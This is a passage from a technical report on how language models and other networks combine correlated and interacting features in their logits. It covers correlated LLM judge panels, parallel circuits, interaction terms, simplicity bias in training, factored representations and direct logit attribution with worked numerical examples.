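n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent signals, where ρ is the correlation given the outcome. Ten signals with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5 = 1.8. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 1/ρ = 2. If each of the ten signals alone gave odds of 4 to 1, the correct combined odds would be about 12 to 1, but full weights would give about a million to one.

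In decision analysis, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones when their estimation errors have a joint normal distribution. It also finds upper limits on the precision that such sources can reach.

Recent measurements come from panels of language models that vote on an answer. These panels combine whole models instead of features inside one model, but researchers can measure the correlation of their errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. *SynthAVE*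 (2026), which validates product labels with a panel of models, reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

More accurate judges can be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, which gives an effective number of 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were much more accurate, each right on 91% to 93% of the examples, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gives an effective number of 1.4. A majority vote of those three was still right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten smaller judges on the same examples. The effective number measures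 how much independent evidence a set of sources holds relative to one of its members, so it cannot rank one set against another when their members differ in quality.

### The loss of parallel circuits

Vaintrob estimates how loss falls with the number of parallel circuits. He assumes that each circuit's error odds are about 1 to 100 and that the features are independent given the outcome. He then multiplies the odds and gets a loss of about 1 in 10,000 for two circuits and 1 in 1,000,000 for three.

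Those figures are the odds of error when all the circuits agree. The average loss is higher, because two circuits that each give the wrong answer on 1% of inputs disagree on about 2% of inputs, and their contributions then cancel. The average loss is 0.056 nats with one circuit, 0.015 with two and 0.0017 with three. It falls quickly, but by much less than a factor of 100 for each added circuit. Vaintrob's factor would hold for the average if a failed circuit contributed nothing instead of favouring the wrong answer, because the network would then have no evidence only when all the circuits failed.

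Both calculations assume that circuits err independently. Suppose instead that each circuit still errs on 1% of inputs, but that 0.1% of inputs (blurred photographs, perhaps) make every circuit err at once. On the remaining inputs, the circuits err independently.

| Number of circuits | Chance that all are wrong, independent errors | Chance that all are wrong, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
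| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

However many circuits the network adds, the chance that all of them are wrong stays above 1 in 1,000. If each circuit still contributes its full 4.6, the average loss eventually rises, because the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer on inputs that mislead every circuit. The loss falls from 0.022 with two circuits to 0.015 with three, then rises to 0.019 with four and 0.046 with ten. With 13 circuits, it is higher than with one.

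Smaller weights fully corrected the sum for the two detectors, but they only partly correct it for three circuits. The correct log-odds are 4.7 when two of the three circuits agree and 6.9 when all three do. An additive model that treats the circuits alike must give a unanimous vote three times the log-odds of a two-to-one vote. The shared failure has therefore created an interaction, because the third circuit's vote adds less when the other two already agree.

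This problem is hard to detect from the effective number. The circuits' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, so three circuits count as 2.5 independent ones. That would give odds of about 100,000 to 1 when they agree, but the correct odds are about 970 to 1. Hossain and colleagues find a related problem in judge panels. When a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

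Kohli's panel shows a floor in real data. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. "Right" means agreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors might be on items where people also disagree. When Kohli grouped items by how much the annotators disagreed, that disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges, or 14% with finer groups.

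### Interaction

The earlier example of two fair coins, with some noise added, shows how much worse a model can do when it ignores an interaction. Suppose the outcome agrees 90% of the time with the coins' exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one coin lands heads. The correct log-odds are 2.20 when the coins differ and −2.20 when they match, so the interaction contrast is −8.79. A model that uses both coins correctly has an average loss of 0.325 nats.

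No additive model can get a loss below 0.693, the loss of always answering 50%, however much data it is trained on. Neither coin is correlated with the outcome, so if a sum of one-coin terms favours the right answer on some inputs, it must favour the wrong answer on others, and the two balance out on average. Cross-entropy penalises favouring the wrong answer more than it rewards favouring the right one by the same amount, so the best sum is zero on every input.

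A researcher who ranked features by the evidence each one gives on its own would discard both coins. But removing either coin from the correct model leaves it with no information about the outcome and raises the loss from 0.325 to 0.693.

Domingos and Pazzani tested a noiseless version with two relevant attributes and six irrelevant ones. Naive Bayes was right 46.1% of the time, about as good as guessing. When they replaced the relevant pair with a single attribute that had a value for each combination, accuracy rose to 100%. This is the same fix as adding a feature for "names a bank and asks for a password" to the spam filter, and it requires knowing which pair to combine.

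Correlation is a poor guide to which attributes to join. In another artificial task, naive Bayes was 92.8% accurate. Joining the two most dependent attributes lowered accuracy to 90.1%, while joining the two least dependent ones raised it to 96.9%. On a dataset of chess endgames, the measured dependence between two attributes explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy after joining them, whereas a direct estimate of accuracy on the training data explained about half.

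Most interactions are weaker than exclusive-or, and ignoring them hurts a model's performance much more on some tasks than on others. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) trains networks that add the outputs of small subnetworks. In the simplest version, each subnetwork receives one feature, and in the others, some subnetworks receive two or more.

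On a dataset of bicycle rentals, adding selected pairs of features to the one-feature version reduced its mean squared error from 0.387 to 0.127. The most important pair was the hour and whether the day was a working day. Rentals peak at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days but stay steady through the afternoon on other days, so no fixed contribution for "8 a.m." can be right for both. In predicting deaths among hospital patients, adding pairs raised the chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived only from 84.8% to 85.5%. For the energy use of household appliances, the one-feature version performed best, with an error of 0.718 compared with 0.945 for an ordinary neural network, which was more prone to overfitting.

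These tables have columns that people chose, such as age or temperature. A language model's later layers can use features that earlier layers built from combinations, so a sum over those features could lose less than a sum over raw inputs. We can't tell how much less from results on tables.

### Separating the two effects

Real features often share evidence and interact at the same time, and the effects can hide each other. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, propose a method called DIP to separate them. It starts from the predictive power v of a set of features, which is how much of the outcome's variance the best possible prediction from those features explains. The importance of a feature is the predictive power lost when it is left out, and DIP splits that loss into three parts:

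v(all features) − v(all but this one) = standalone + interaction − dependence

The standalone part is the feature's predictive power by itself. The interaction part is the variance of the difference between the best predictor that uses all the features and the best predictor that adds a function of this feature to a function of all the others. The dependence part measures how well this feature can predict the others' function in that additive predictor and how well the others can predict this feature's function, then adds twice the covariance of the two functions. König and colleagues prove that the split is unique under mild conditions.

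Applied to the two examples above, with each figure as a share of the outcome's variance, it gives:

| | Standalone | Interaction | Dependence | Lost if the feature is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two detectors | 36% | 0 | 29% | 7% |
| One of the two coins | 0 | 64% | 0 | 64% |

A single importance score would give only the last column, where a coin appears nine times as important as a detector, even though the detector is useful alone and the coin is not.

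Measuring the predictive power of every subset of features can fail to reveal whether the features interact or depend on each other. König and colleagues show this with two datasets. In both, each of two features explains half the variance alone, and together they explain all of it. The features neither interact nor depend on each other in the first dataset, but they do both in the second, where the gain from interaction (26% of the variance) exactly offsets the loss from dependence.

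Dependence can also make features *more* useful together. Suppose an exam score is 4 points for doing the homework plus 2 points for attending a review session, and students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone predicts nothing, because the missing homework cancels its benefit. Attendance becomes informative once the homework is known, even though the score is a plain sum with no interaction. A similar pattern appeared in a dataset of wines. Residual sugar and density rise together but have opposite effects on quality, so sugar had a high importance score mostly because of the other features. Citric acid was one of the best single predictors but had an importance score near zero, because the other features, especially volatile acidity, carried much of the same information.

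DIP's dependence part does not measure double counting. If the two detectors never copied each other, their full weights of evidence would add exactly, but the dependence part would still be 19%, because two good detectors of the same outcome usually agree. Copying accounts only for the rise from 19% to 29%.

DIP's interaction part also differs from an interaction between logits, because König and colleagues define DIP for squared error, which for a yes-or-no outcome means working with probabilities. For example, a model's logit might be −4 with neither of two features, −2 with only one and 0 with both. The interaction contrast of the logits is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 1.8%, 11.9% and 50%, and their contrast is 28 percentage points, so DIP would find an interaction even though the features' contributions to the logit are additive. DIP also describes the data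 through the best possible predictor, so a network that has learned a cruder predictor can add its contributions where DIP finds a strong interaction.

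## Why a model may treat correlated features as independent

For many pairs of features, the correct log-odds are not the sum of the features' separate contributions. In *logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits*, Vaintrob suggests that a model might add them anyway because neural networks consist mostly of additions, which makes additive evidence easy to combine. But networks also have nonlinear parts that can compute interactions, so there must be a further reason why training would leave the interactions out.

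### The cost of storing interactions

Suppose a model represents 10,000 features. An additive logit model needs 10,000 weights for each output, plus a constant. A separate interaction term for every pair of features would add about 50 million weights per output (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that makes 500 million weights for single features and about 2.5 trillion for pairs.

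No current model could store all those terms separately, but it might not have to, because interactions that follow a common pattern can share weights. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, trained a simplified transformer on artificial sequences whose tokens interact in groups of four. The sequences have 20 positions and ten kinds of token, so storing a separate number for every combination of four positions and four tokens would take about 48 million numbers. Three layers, each with a 20-by-20 matrix and a 10-by-10 matrix, were enough to reproduce the interactions with 1,500 weights in all. The interactions had a regular structure by design. The argument that a model lacks room to store interactions is therefore strong when they are all different, but weak when they follow a pattern.

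### How often an interaction matters

An interaction term for two features changes the logit only on inputs where both are active. If each feature is active on one token in 1,000 and the two are independent in the data, both are active on one token in a million.

Suppose also that an outcome has a probability of 10% when neither feature is active and 50% when either or both are, because the second feature only repeats the first one's evidence. Each feature alone raises the log-odds from −2.20 to 0. Adding both contributions in full gives log-odds of 2.20, or a probability of 90% instead of 50%. This mistake adds an average of 0.51 nats to the loss on a token with both features, but only 0.51 nats in total per million tokens. Leaving out one of the features would add about 1,000 times as much.

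Correlated features are active together more often, which changes this calculation. In the table, each feature is still active on one token in 1,000, and losses are in nats per million tokens. The last column gives the loss after the two weights are adjusted to make the sum as accurate as possible.

| Share of one feature's tokens that also have the other | Tokens per million with both | Loss with full contributions | Loss with the best sum |
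|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 51 | 45 |
| 50% | 500 | 255 | 98 |
| 90% | 900 | 460 | 27 |

At 50% overlap, leaving out the interaction adds almost 200 times as much error as it does for independent features, even with the best weights. The added error is smaller at 90% overlap, because the best sum is nearly right when both features are active and is wrong mostly on tokens with only one of them, which are rare. So rarity is a good reason to ignore interactions between unrelated features, a fairly good one for features that almost always occur together, and the weakest for moderately correlated features.

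Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. In their account, a network learns a more complex feature only when the feature shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. Even a very small saving per example can therefore justify a more complex feature if there is enough data. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the predicted order.

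We can apply the same test to the two independent features above. Specifying one of 50 million pairs takes about 26 bits, and a weight might take another 16, for a total of 42 bits or 29 nats. At 0.51 nats per million tokens, the interaction term saves that much after about 57 million tokens, and large language models train on trillions. The obstacle is therefore the model's fixed size. It has to give up something else to store the term, and a new single feature of the same strength would save 1,000 times as many nats. By this argument, larger models should leave out fewer interactions.

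### What training learns first

Rende and colleagues also tested whether transformers learn additive effects before interactions. Their models predict a hidden token from the visible ones. If tokens interact only in pairs, the hidden token's logits are a sum of one term per visible token, so the logit model is additive. If tokens also interact in groups of three, the logits include terms for pairs of visible tokens, which are what this report calls interactions.

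On the artificial sequences, the three-layer model's loss fell to the level of the best additive model and plateaued. It then fell to the level of the best model with groups of three, plateaued again, and reached the level for groups of four. For natural text, Rende and colleagues made synthetic copies of a Wikipedia dataset, each preserving interactions only up to a chosen order. They trained a standard transformer with four attention blocks on the real text and tested it on the copies. For about 20 passes through the data, its loss fell similarly on all the copies. After about 60 passes, it stopped improving on the low-order copies but kept improving on the high-order ones.

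A simplified version of the model, with two layers and a number for each token, shows why this happens. It predicts

y = Σ b(j) x(j) + Σ b(j) a(j,k) a(j,l) x(k) x(l)

where the x's are the inputs, the b's are the second layer's weights and the a's are the first layer's. The first sum is additive and the second contains the interactions. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. A change in b(j) affects the output directly through x(j), but the effect of a change in a(j,k) is multiplied by other weights, which are small at the start of training. If those weights are all about 0.01, the interaction part begins to learn thousands of times more slowly.

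The same equations show when the model starts to allow for correlation. With normally distributed inputs and the first layer at zero, the weights b change at the rate h − Cb, where h lists each input's covariance with the target and C holds the covariances between inputs. Suppose two inputs have variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.6 with the target. Both weights start at zero and grow at a rate of 0.6, exactly as if the inputs were independent. Once they reach w, the rate is 0.6 − 1.5w, so they stop at 0.4. With uncorrelated inputs they would reach 0.6. The model therefore ignores the correlation only at the very start of training, and its weights never reach full size. (This version minimises squared error, so it is only a guide to what happens with cross-entropy.)

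More recent work supports the same order of learning. Barez and colleagues' review treats it as an established pattern in language models and other networks. *Position* (2026) cites two findings from 2025: a language model's predictions follow overall word frequencies very early in training, and soon afterwards the model contains a subnetwork that predicts each token from the one before it. Word frequencies correspond to the constant in an additive model, and the previous token corresponds to a single feature.

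These findings could be due to frequency rather than simplicity. A combination of features can't be more common than its rarest member, so a network that learned frequent patterns first would also learn single features before most interactions. *Position* itself raises this possibility. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that both simplicity and frequency affect which features networks learn first.

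A model can also finish training without learning an interaction. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with plain feed-forward networks on noisy parity tasks, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1. With two bits, this is the exclusive-or, which no additive model can learn. The transformers overfitted less but had difficulty learning complex, highly predictive features, even with a lot of data and long training.

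### Five hidden processes

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose and directly test the *factored world hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that transformers tend to represent each part of the world in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, even when a larger representation would predict better.

Small transformers were trained on sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. Each process has an internal state that changes over time, and at each step it emits one of three or four symbols, depending on the process. Each combination of five symbols, one from each process, is a single token, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The transformer receives only the token numbers, with no indication that five processes produced them.

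To predict the next token well, a model has to track what the earlier tokens reveal about the hidden states. It can do this in two ways:

- **Joint.** The model tracks all combinations of states. Each process has a three-dimensional state space, so there are 3⁵ = 243 numbers. They must add up to 1, which leaves 242 dimensions.
- **Factored.** The model tracks each process separately, with two dimensions for each, or 10 in total.

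The factored version cannot record dependence between processes. Suppose two processes have two states each. They could be both in state 1 or both in state 2, with equal probability, or all four combinations could be equally likely. The factored version is the same in both cases, because each process has a 50% chance of being in each state.

Shai and colleagues counted how many dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the variation in the model's activations. The joint geometry would need about 135 and the factored geometry 10. The model's count began near 100, fell below 10 early in training and settled at 11. The subspaces for the five processes were also close to orthogonal. The main model was only 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the full joint geometry, so it could have learned the factored geometry just for lack of space. But models 480 dimensions wide also learned the factored geometry.

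In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on symbols from earlier ones. This made their states correlated, but the count still settled at 10. The factored version loses no information here because the tokens reveal every symbol, so a model can use the earlier processes' symbols to update its estimate for each process separately. The transformer therefore handled correlated parts separately in a case where doing so was correct.

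The third experiment made the factored version inaccurate. A noisy channel replaced some tokens with random ones, at rates from 0.1% to 50%. If a token is very unlikely given what the model has inferred about the first process, it is probably noise, so it gives no information about the second process either. Evidence about one process therefore affects how much the model should learn about the others, and separate estimates lose information. Even so, at every noise level the models first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to that number at low noise levels, but at higher levels they gradually expanded and their predictions improved.

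This is good evidence that Vaintrob's claim holds temporarily, because the models first ignored a dependence that would have helped them and later learned some of it. The cause could be the order of learning that Rende and colleagues found, since dependence between processes is a more complex pattern than the behaviour of each one. The measure's 95% threshold could also miss some information about dependence if a model stores it in directions with little variation.

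### What the experiment says about logits

The condition that Shai and colleagues use is different from independence given the outcome. They require the hidden parts to remain independent once the model has seen the tokens. Formally, each token x updates the joint state through an operator T(x) that is a product of separate operators:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ Tₙ(x)

Independence given the outcome is a condition on the evidence. For example, two tests for a disease might be independent given whether the patient has it. But if one test reacts to either of two diseases, the diseases are no longer independent after a positive result, because finding one would explain the result and make the other less likely.

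A factored state doesn't guarantee additive logits either. Suppose two hidden parts each emit A or B, each token is the pair of symbols they emit, and the model's state gives each part's chance of emitting A as 0.9 or 0.1. Without noise, changing the second part's chance from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the logit of AA relative to AB by 4.39, whatever the first part's chance is. If a noisy channel replaces 20% of tokens with one of the four possible tokens at random, the same change adds 3.49 when the first part's chance is 0.9, but only 1.49 when it is 0.1. The interaction contrast is 2.0, even though the state consists of two separate estimates.

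Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward, showed the pattern less clearly. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions matched the factored prediction, but one with 64 used about 16 of them. LSTMs, a more complex type, used more dimensions than predicted even when they had only 32. Both types still used far fewer dimensions than the joint geometry requires.

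### From small models to large ones

Shai and colleagues call it "plausible" that their hypothesis extends to large models, because these models have far more to represent and so more to gain from factoring. Their experiments don't test whether it does.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to processes that influence each other, again with small transformers and synthetic data. For three to five processes, the models used almost exactly as many dimensions as the factored geometry predicts. Replacing the estimate for one process with an estimate from another sequence changed the model's predictions almost as it should, though not for every process tested. When the researchers hid the output of one process, the best predictor could no longer treat the parts separately and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The trained models also used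 more dimensions, 27 on average compared with 16 when they saw every output. This suggests that transformers represent dependence when prediction requires it.

There is less evidence from full-size language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) finds that these models also track the hidden states of an unfamiliar process when they read sequences from it, and that this information affects their predictions. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) looked for separate representations in ten language models. They used documents that changed language every three sentences and topic every four, and measured how well the models' activations recorded the number of sentences since each change.

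The two counts combined almost additively. Interaction explained 10% of the variation between the average activations for each combination, compared with 5% expected from sampling error alone and about 50% with shuffled labels. Removing the two-dimensional plane for the language count reduced the accuracy of reading that count from 90% to 43%, while removing the topic plane left the accuracy at 89%. However, the planes were not orthogonal. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted the language count inside a model, the probabilities of English and German continuations did not change consistently, so we can infer little about the logits from the additive pattern in the activations. The two counts were also independent by design, so the experiment doesn't show what these models do with correlated features.

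### Why features have fixed directions

Adding contributions is easier if a feature has the same direction in activation space whatever else is present. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give an earlier explanation of such directions in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They describe text in terms of yes-or-no concepts and study the difference between the output embeddings of two tokens that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They prove that the differences for a given concept are parallel, apart from directions used only by contexts that fix the concept, if the model's log-odds for the concept are the same in every context that leaves it open. Concepts that are independent in the training data satisfy this condition.

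Jiang and colleagues' first argument generally doesn't cover correlated concepts, so they give a second one, based on training. Learning that a context rules out one value of a concept requires a very large logit difference. For a simplified version of this problem, they prove that gradient descent turns the difference vectors towards a single direction. In simulations, linear structure appeared even when the concepts depended on each other in randomly chosen ways.

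Parallel vectors can have different lengths, though. Gender might have the same direction for commoners and royalty but change a logit by 2 for commoners and by 5 for royalty, which is an interaction contrast of 3. This theory therefore explains how a feature gets a fixed direction, but not why its contribution should have a fixed size.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute the directions to architecture instead. Parts of a transformer communicate through linear maps, and a linear map can read a feature only from directions that are the same in every context. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) reached only about 20%. In other runs, the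 usual linear structure appeared and the probe succeeded. So training alone doesn't always produce linear structure. Their theorem applies only to features that a linear map can already read.

Saurez and colleagues also argue that a model with more tokens than dimensions must reuse directions, and that this does little harm because features interfere only when they occur together. Like the rarity argument, this is weaker for correlated features, which occur together more often.

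### Allowing for correlation without interaction terms

Interaction terms take extra storage, may rarely apply, and may be learned late. These reasons could explain why a model has none, but not why it would give correlated features their full weights of evidence. Changing the size of an existing weight takes no extra storage and affects every input where the feature is active, and in Rende and colleagues' equations this change begins almost as soon as training starts. A model that has shrunk its weights to allow for overlapping evidence has not ignored the correlation, even if its logits are an exact sum of feature contributions.

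In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show a network using correlation in this way. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. When words are correlated, overlap between their feature directions can help the network reconstruct them. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The standard account instead treats overlap as noise that the network must filter out.

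Before the final nonlinear step, the reconstruction of each word is a constant plus one term for every word present:

|w(i)|² f(i) + Σ w(i)·w(j) f(j) + b(i)

Here f(j) is 1 if word j is present and 0 if not, and w(j) is its direction. There are no interaction terms, yet the overlaps w(i)·w(j) follow the correlations in the text. Filtering out the noise requires squared weights that add up to roughly the number of words, or 10,000 here. If the network uses the correlations instead, the sum need only be about its number of internal dimensions, which would be 1,000 for a network of that width. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours using the correlations, and Prieto and colleagues found more of this structure in networks trained with it. They also found it in networks with few internal dimensions.

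## Writing a logit as a sum of feature contributions

The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained have a formula with one term per word. A researcher has to construct such a formula for a language model, and several choices affect the size of every term.

The researcher first chooses an outcome and an alternative, then works with the difference between their logits. This leaves out any feature that raises both logits equally. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) criticise earlier research for this omission. That research studied how a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". The difference shows why the model favours "Mary" over "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. Chughtai and colleagues instead subtract the average logit of the whole vocabulary from the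 logit of the correct answer. This captures both kinds of evidence, but the alternative is now an average over tens of thousands of tokens, most of which would make no sense in the sentence.

The researcher then chooses a layer and a list of features in it, often the directions of an SAE. If it is the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come between the features and the logits, so the researcher can compute each contribution directly from the weights. Features in earlier layers also affect the logits through the later blocks, and the researcher has to measure those effects by experiment.

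### A worked example

Suppose a model with a four-dimensional residual stream is choosing between "rue" and "street". Subtracting the unembedding column for "street" from the column for "rue" gives (5, −5, 2.5, 0). The logit difference is the dot product of this vector with the normalised stream.

On one input, the final stream is (7, 5, 5, 1). An SAE splits it into a constant vector, two features, and a remainder that the SAE does not reconstruct. The feature "the text is in French" has strength 2 and direction (3, 0, 1, 0), and the feature "the text mentions Paris" has strength 1 and direction (2, 1, 0, 0). The normalisation divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries, which is √(100/4) = 5.

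| Part of the stream | Vector | Dot product | Contribution (divided by 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (−2, 4, 4, 1) | −20 | −4 |
| French | (6, 0, 2, 0) | 35 | 7 |
| Paris | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Remainder | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | (7, 5, 5, 1) | 22.5 | 4.5 |

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. In general, the contribution of feature i to the lead of outcome A over outcome B is

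(z(i) − r(i)) × d(i) · (u(A) − u(B)) / s

where z(i) is the feature's strength, d(i) its direction, u(A) and u(B) the two unembedding columns and s the scale of the normalisation. The remaining symbol, r(i), is the strength that counts as "absent". In the table it is zero.

### What counts as absent

Suppose the researcher uses the average strength of French over a large set of texts as the reference value instead of zero. If the average is 0.4, the contribution of French falls from 7 to (2 − 0.4) × 3.5 = 5.6, and the other 1.4 moves into the constant. The total is still 4.5, and French still contributes the same amount to the difference in the logit between any two inputs.

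The choice matters more when features interact. For example, suppose a logit is a + 2b + 3ab, where a and b are each 0 or 1. Changing a from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the logit if b is 0, 4 if b is 1, and 2.5 if b is set to an average of 0.5, so a has no single contribution that holds for every value of b.

The reference value also determines which evidence a contribution covers. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is". To measure a component's effect, they replaced its output with its average over prompts about various countries. This average still contains the information that the answer is a capital city, so the measured effect comes from naming France rather than another country. Replacing the output with zero would remove both kinds of information.

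### The final normalisation

The contributions in the table add up because each is divided by the same scale, 5, which is computed from the whole stream. LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, also subtracts the stream's average entry, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned constant. Those steps act on each term separately or only change the constant, so the terms affect each other only through the division.

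In their appendix, Chughtai and colleagues give a formula for direct logit attribution that applies LayerNorm to each component's output separately. Taken literally, this would give every component its own scale, and the results would not add up to the logit. The formula is probably shorthand, since their main text treats LayerNorm as a single scaling factor. They also note that this factor varies slightly between prompts, so a component that writes the same vector on two prompts can make slightly different contributions to the logit.

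Removing a feature changes the scale of all the others. Without French, the stream in the example is (1, 5, 3, 1), and its root mean square is 3 instead of 5. Paris's contribution rises from 1 to 1.67, and the constant falls from −4 to −6.67. The logit difference drops by 8.67, from 4.5 to −4.17, although French contributed only 7.

The normalisation can make two features interact even when their directions simply add in the stream. Removing only Paris gives a logit difference of 4.28, and removing both features gives −6.74. The interaction contrast is 4.50 − 4.28 + 4.17 − 6.74, or about −2.3. It would be zero if the scale were fixed. The effect is large here because French makes up so much of a very small stream. Removing a feature that accounts for 1% of the stream's squared length and is orthogonal to the rest changes the scale by only about 0.5%.

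### Fitting contributions to ablations

Instead of reading contributions from the weights, a researcher can run the model with different combinations of features removed and find the sum that best fits the resulting logits. For the four runs above, the best fit is a constant of −6.15, plus 9.84 for French and 1.40 for Paris. Because of the interaction, this sum differs from the model's logit by 0.59 on every run.

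These numbers differ from the 7 and 1 in the table because the fit includes everything that changes when a feature is missing. In this example, only the scale changes. Removing a feature from an earlier layer also changes what later layers compute, and some of those layers may contain backup components that compensate for the missing feature. Direct logit attribution measures only the effect that reaches the logits without passing through later blocks, so a feature can have a large direct contribution but a small effect when removed, or the reverse.

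Either way, the explanation should include what the features leave out. On a single input, this is the remainder, 0.5 in the table. Over many inputs, researchers usually report the share of the logit's variance that the sum explains. Giving each term as a percentage of a single total is less useful because terms with opposite signs cancel. French contributes 7 to a total of 4.5, or 156%.

### When the sum holds by construction

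In any network with a linear output layer, the logit is a sum of terms from the last layer, even if the network has learned an exclusive-or. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a network computes

logit = 6 × max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 6 × max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 3

The logit is 3 when the coins differ and −3 when they match. It is exactly the sum of a constant and one term from each of two hidden units, but each term depends on both coins, so the coins still interact.

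So the sum is evidence that a model treats features as independent only if each term depends on its own feature alone. In the "rue" example, the strength of the French direction might fall from 2 to 1.5 whenever a French text mentions Paris. French would then contribute 5.25 instead of 7, which is an interaction between the two properties of the text. To detect it, the researcher has to change the text and see whether the strength of the French direction changes. Removing the two directions from the final stream could not reveal the interaction, because it happens before the directions get their strengths.

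In a middle layer, a feature need not add a fixed amount to the logit, so finding that it does would be more informative. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with three kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded the change in every logit. They compared each run with one that used the complete SAE reconstruction, not the original activations, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of the feature.

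Few features changed the logits in the same direction every time. Features that help the model recall which country a city is in had more consistent effects than features for copying words or following rules given in the prompt, but even these effects usually spread over several directions. This variation is less surprising for copying, since a feature that helps copy a word should favour whichever word the prompt contains. The findings do not rule out additivity for every outcome, because Hoang and colleagues look at all the logits together. A feature could add a constant amount to the difference between two words' logits while its effects on the other logits vary.

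### What a single linear feature cannot express

After the last feed-forward block, a feature can change the logits only in fixed proportions. If its strength is z, the ratio of the probabilities of words A and B is

P(A) / P(B) = exp(k × z + c)

where k is the feature's effect on the logit difference per unit of strength and c is the contribution of everything else. As z grows, the ratio always rises if k is positive and always falls if k is negative.

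This does not restrict a feature that is either present or absent, since such a feature needs only one logit change for each word. But increasing some quantities raises the ratio of two words' probabilities in one range and lowers it in another. For example, suppose weather reports call a day "pleasant" rather than "unpleasant" with odds of 1 to 9 at 0°C, 9 to 1 at 20°C and 1 to 9 at 40°C. The log-odds are −2.20, 2.20 and −2.20, and no linear function of temperature fits all three.

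A model can fit them with two linear features. The strength of the first is the temperature divided by 20, and each unit adds 4.39 to the logit difference. The strength of the second is zero up to 20°C, then rises by one unit for every further 20 degrees, and each unit subtracts 8.79. At 40°C, the first feature adds 8.79 and the second subtracts the same amount, which leaves only the constant of −2.20.

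An SAE might find both features exactly, and their contributions would add exactly, but neither would make much sense alone. A researcher who found only the first would conclude that hotter is always more pleasant. The second activates only when the first does, and it corrects the first one's error. Together, their contributions form a single curve that gives the evidence from temperature. An additive logit model allows such curves, but direct logit attribution after the last layer splits them into straight pieces.

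This limit should matter most in shallow models. A single-layer model must produce the curve from features that act directly on the logits, whereas a deeper model can compute "pleasant temperature" in an early layer and use it later as one feature.

### Image patches

Researchers can also build a network in which each term depends only on its own feature. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this for photographs in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their BagNets modify ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, so that each unit of the final layer receives information from only a small square of the image. The network computes a logit for every class from each square, averages these logits over the whole image and applies softmax to the averages.

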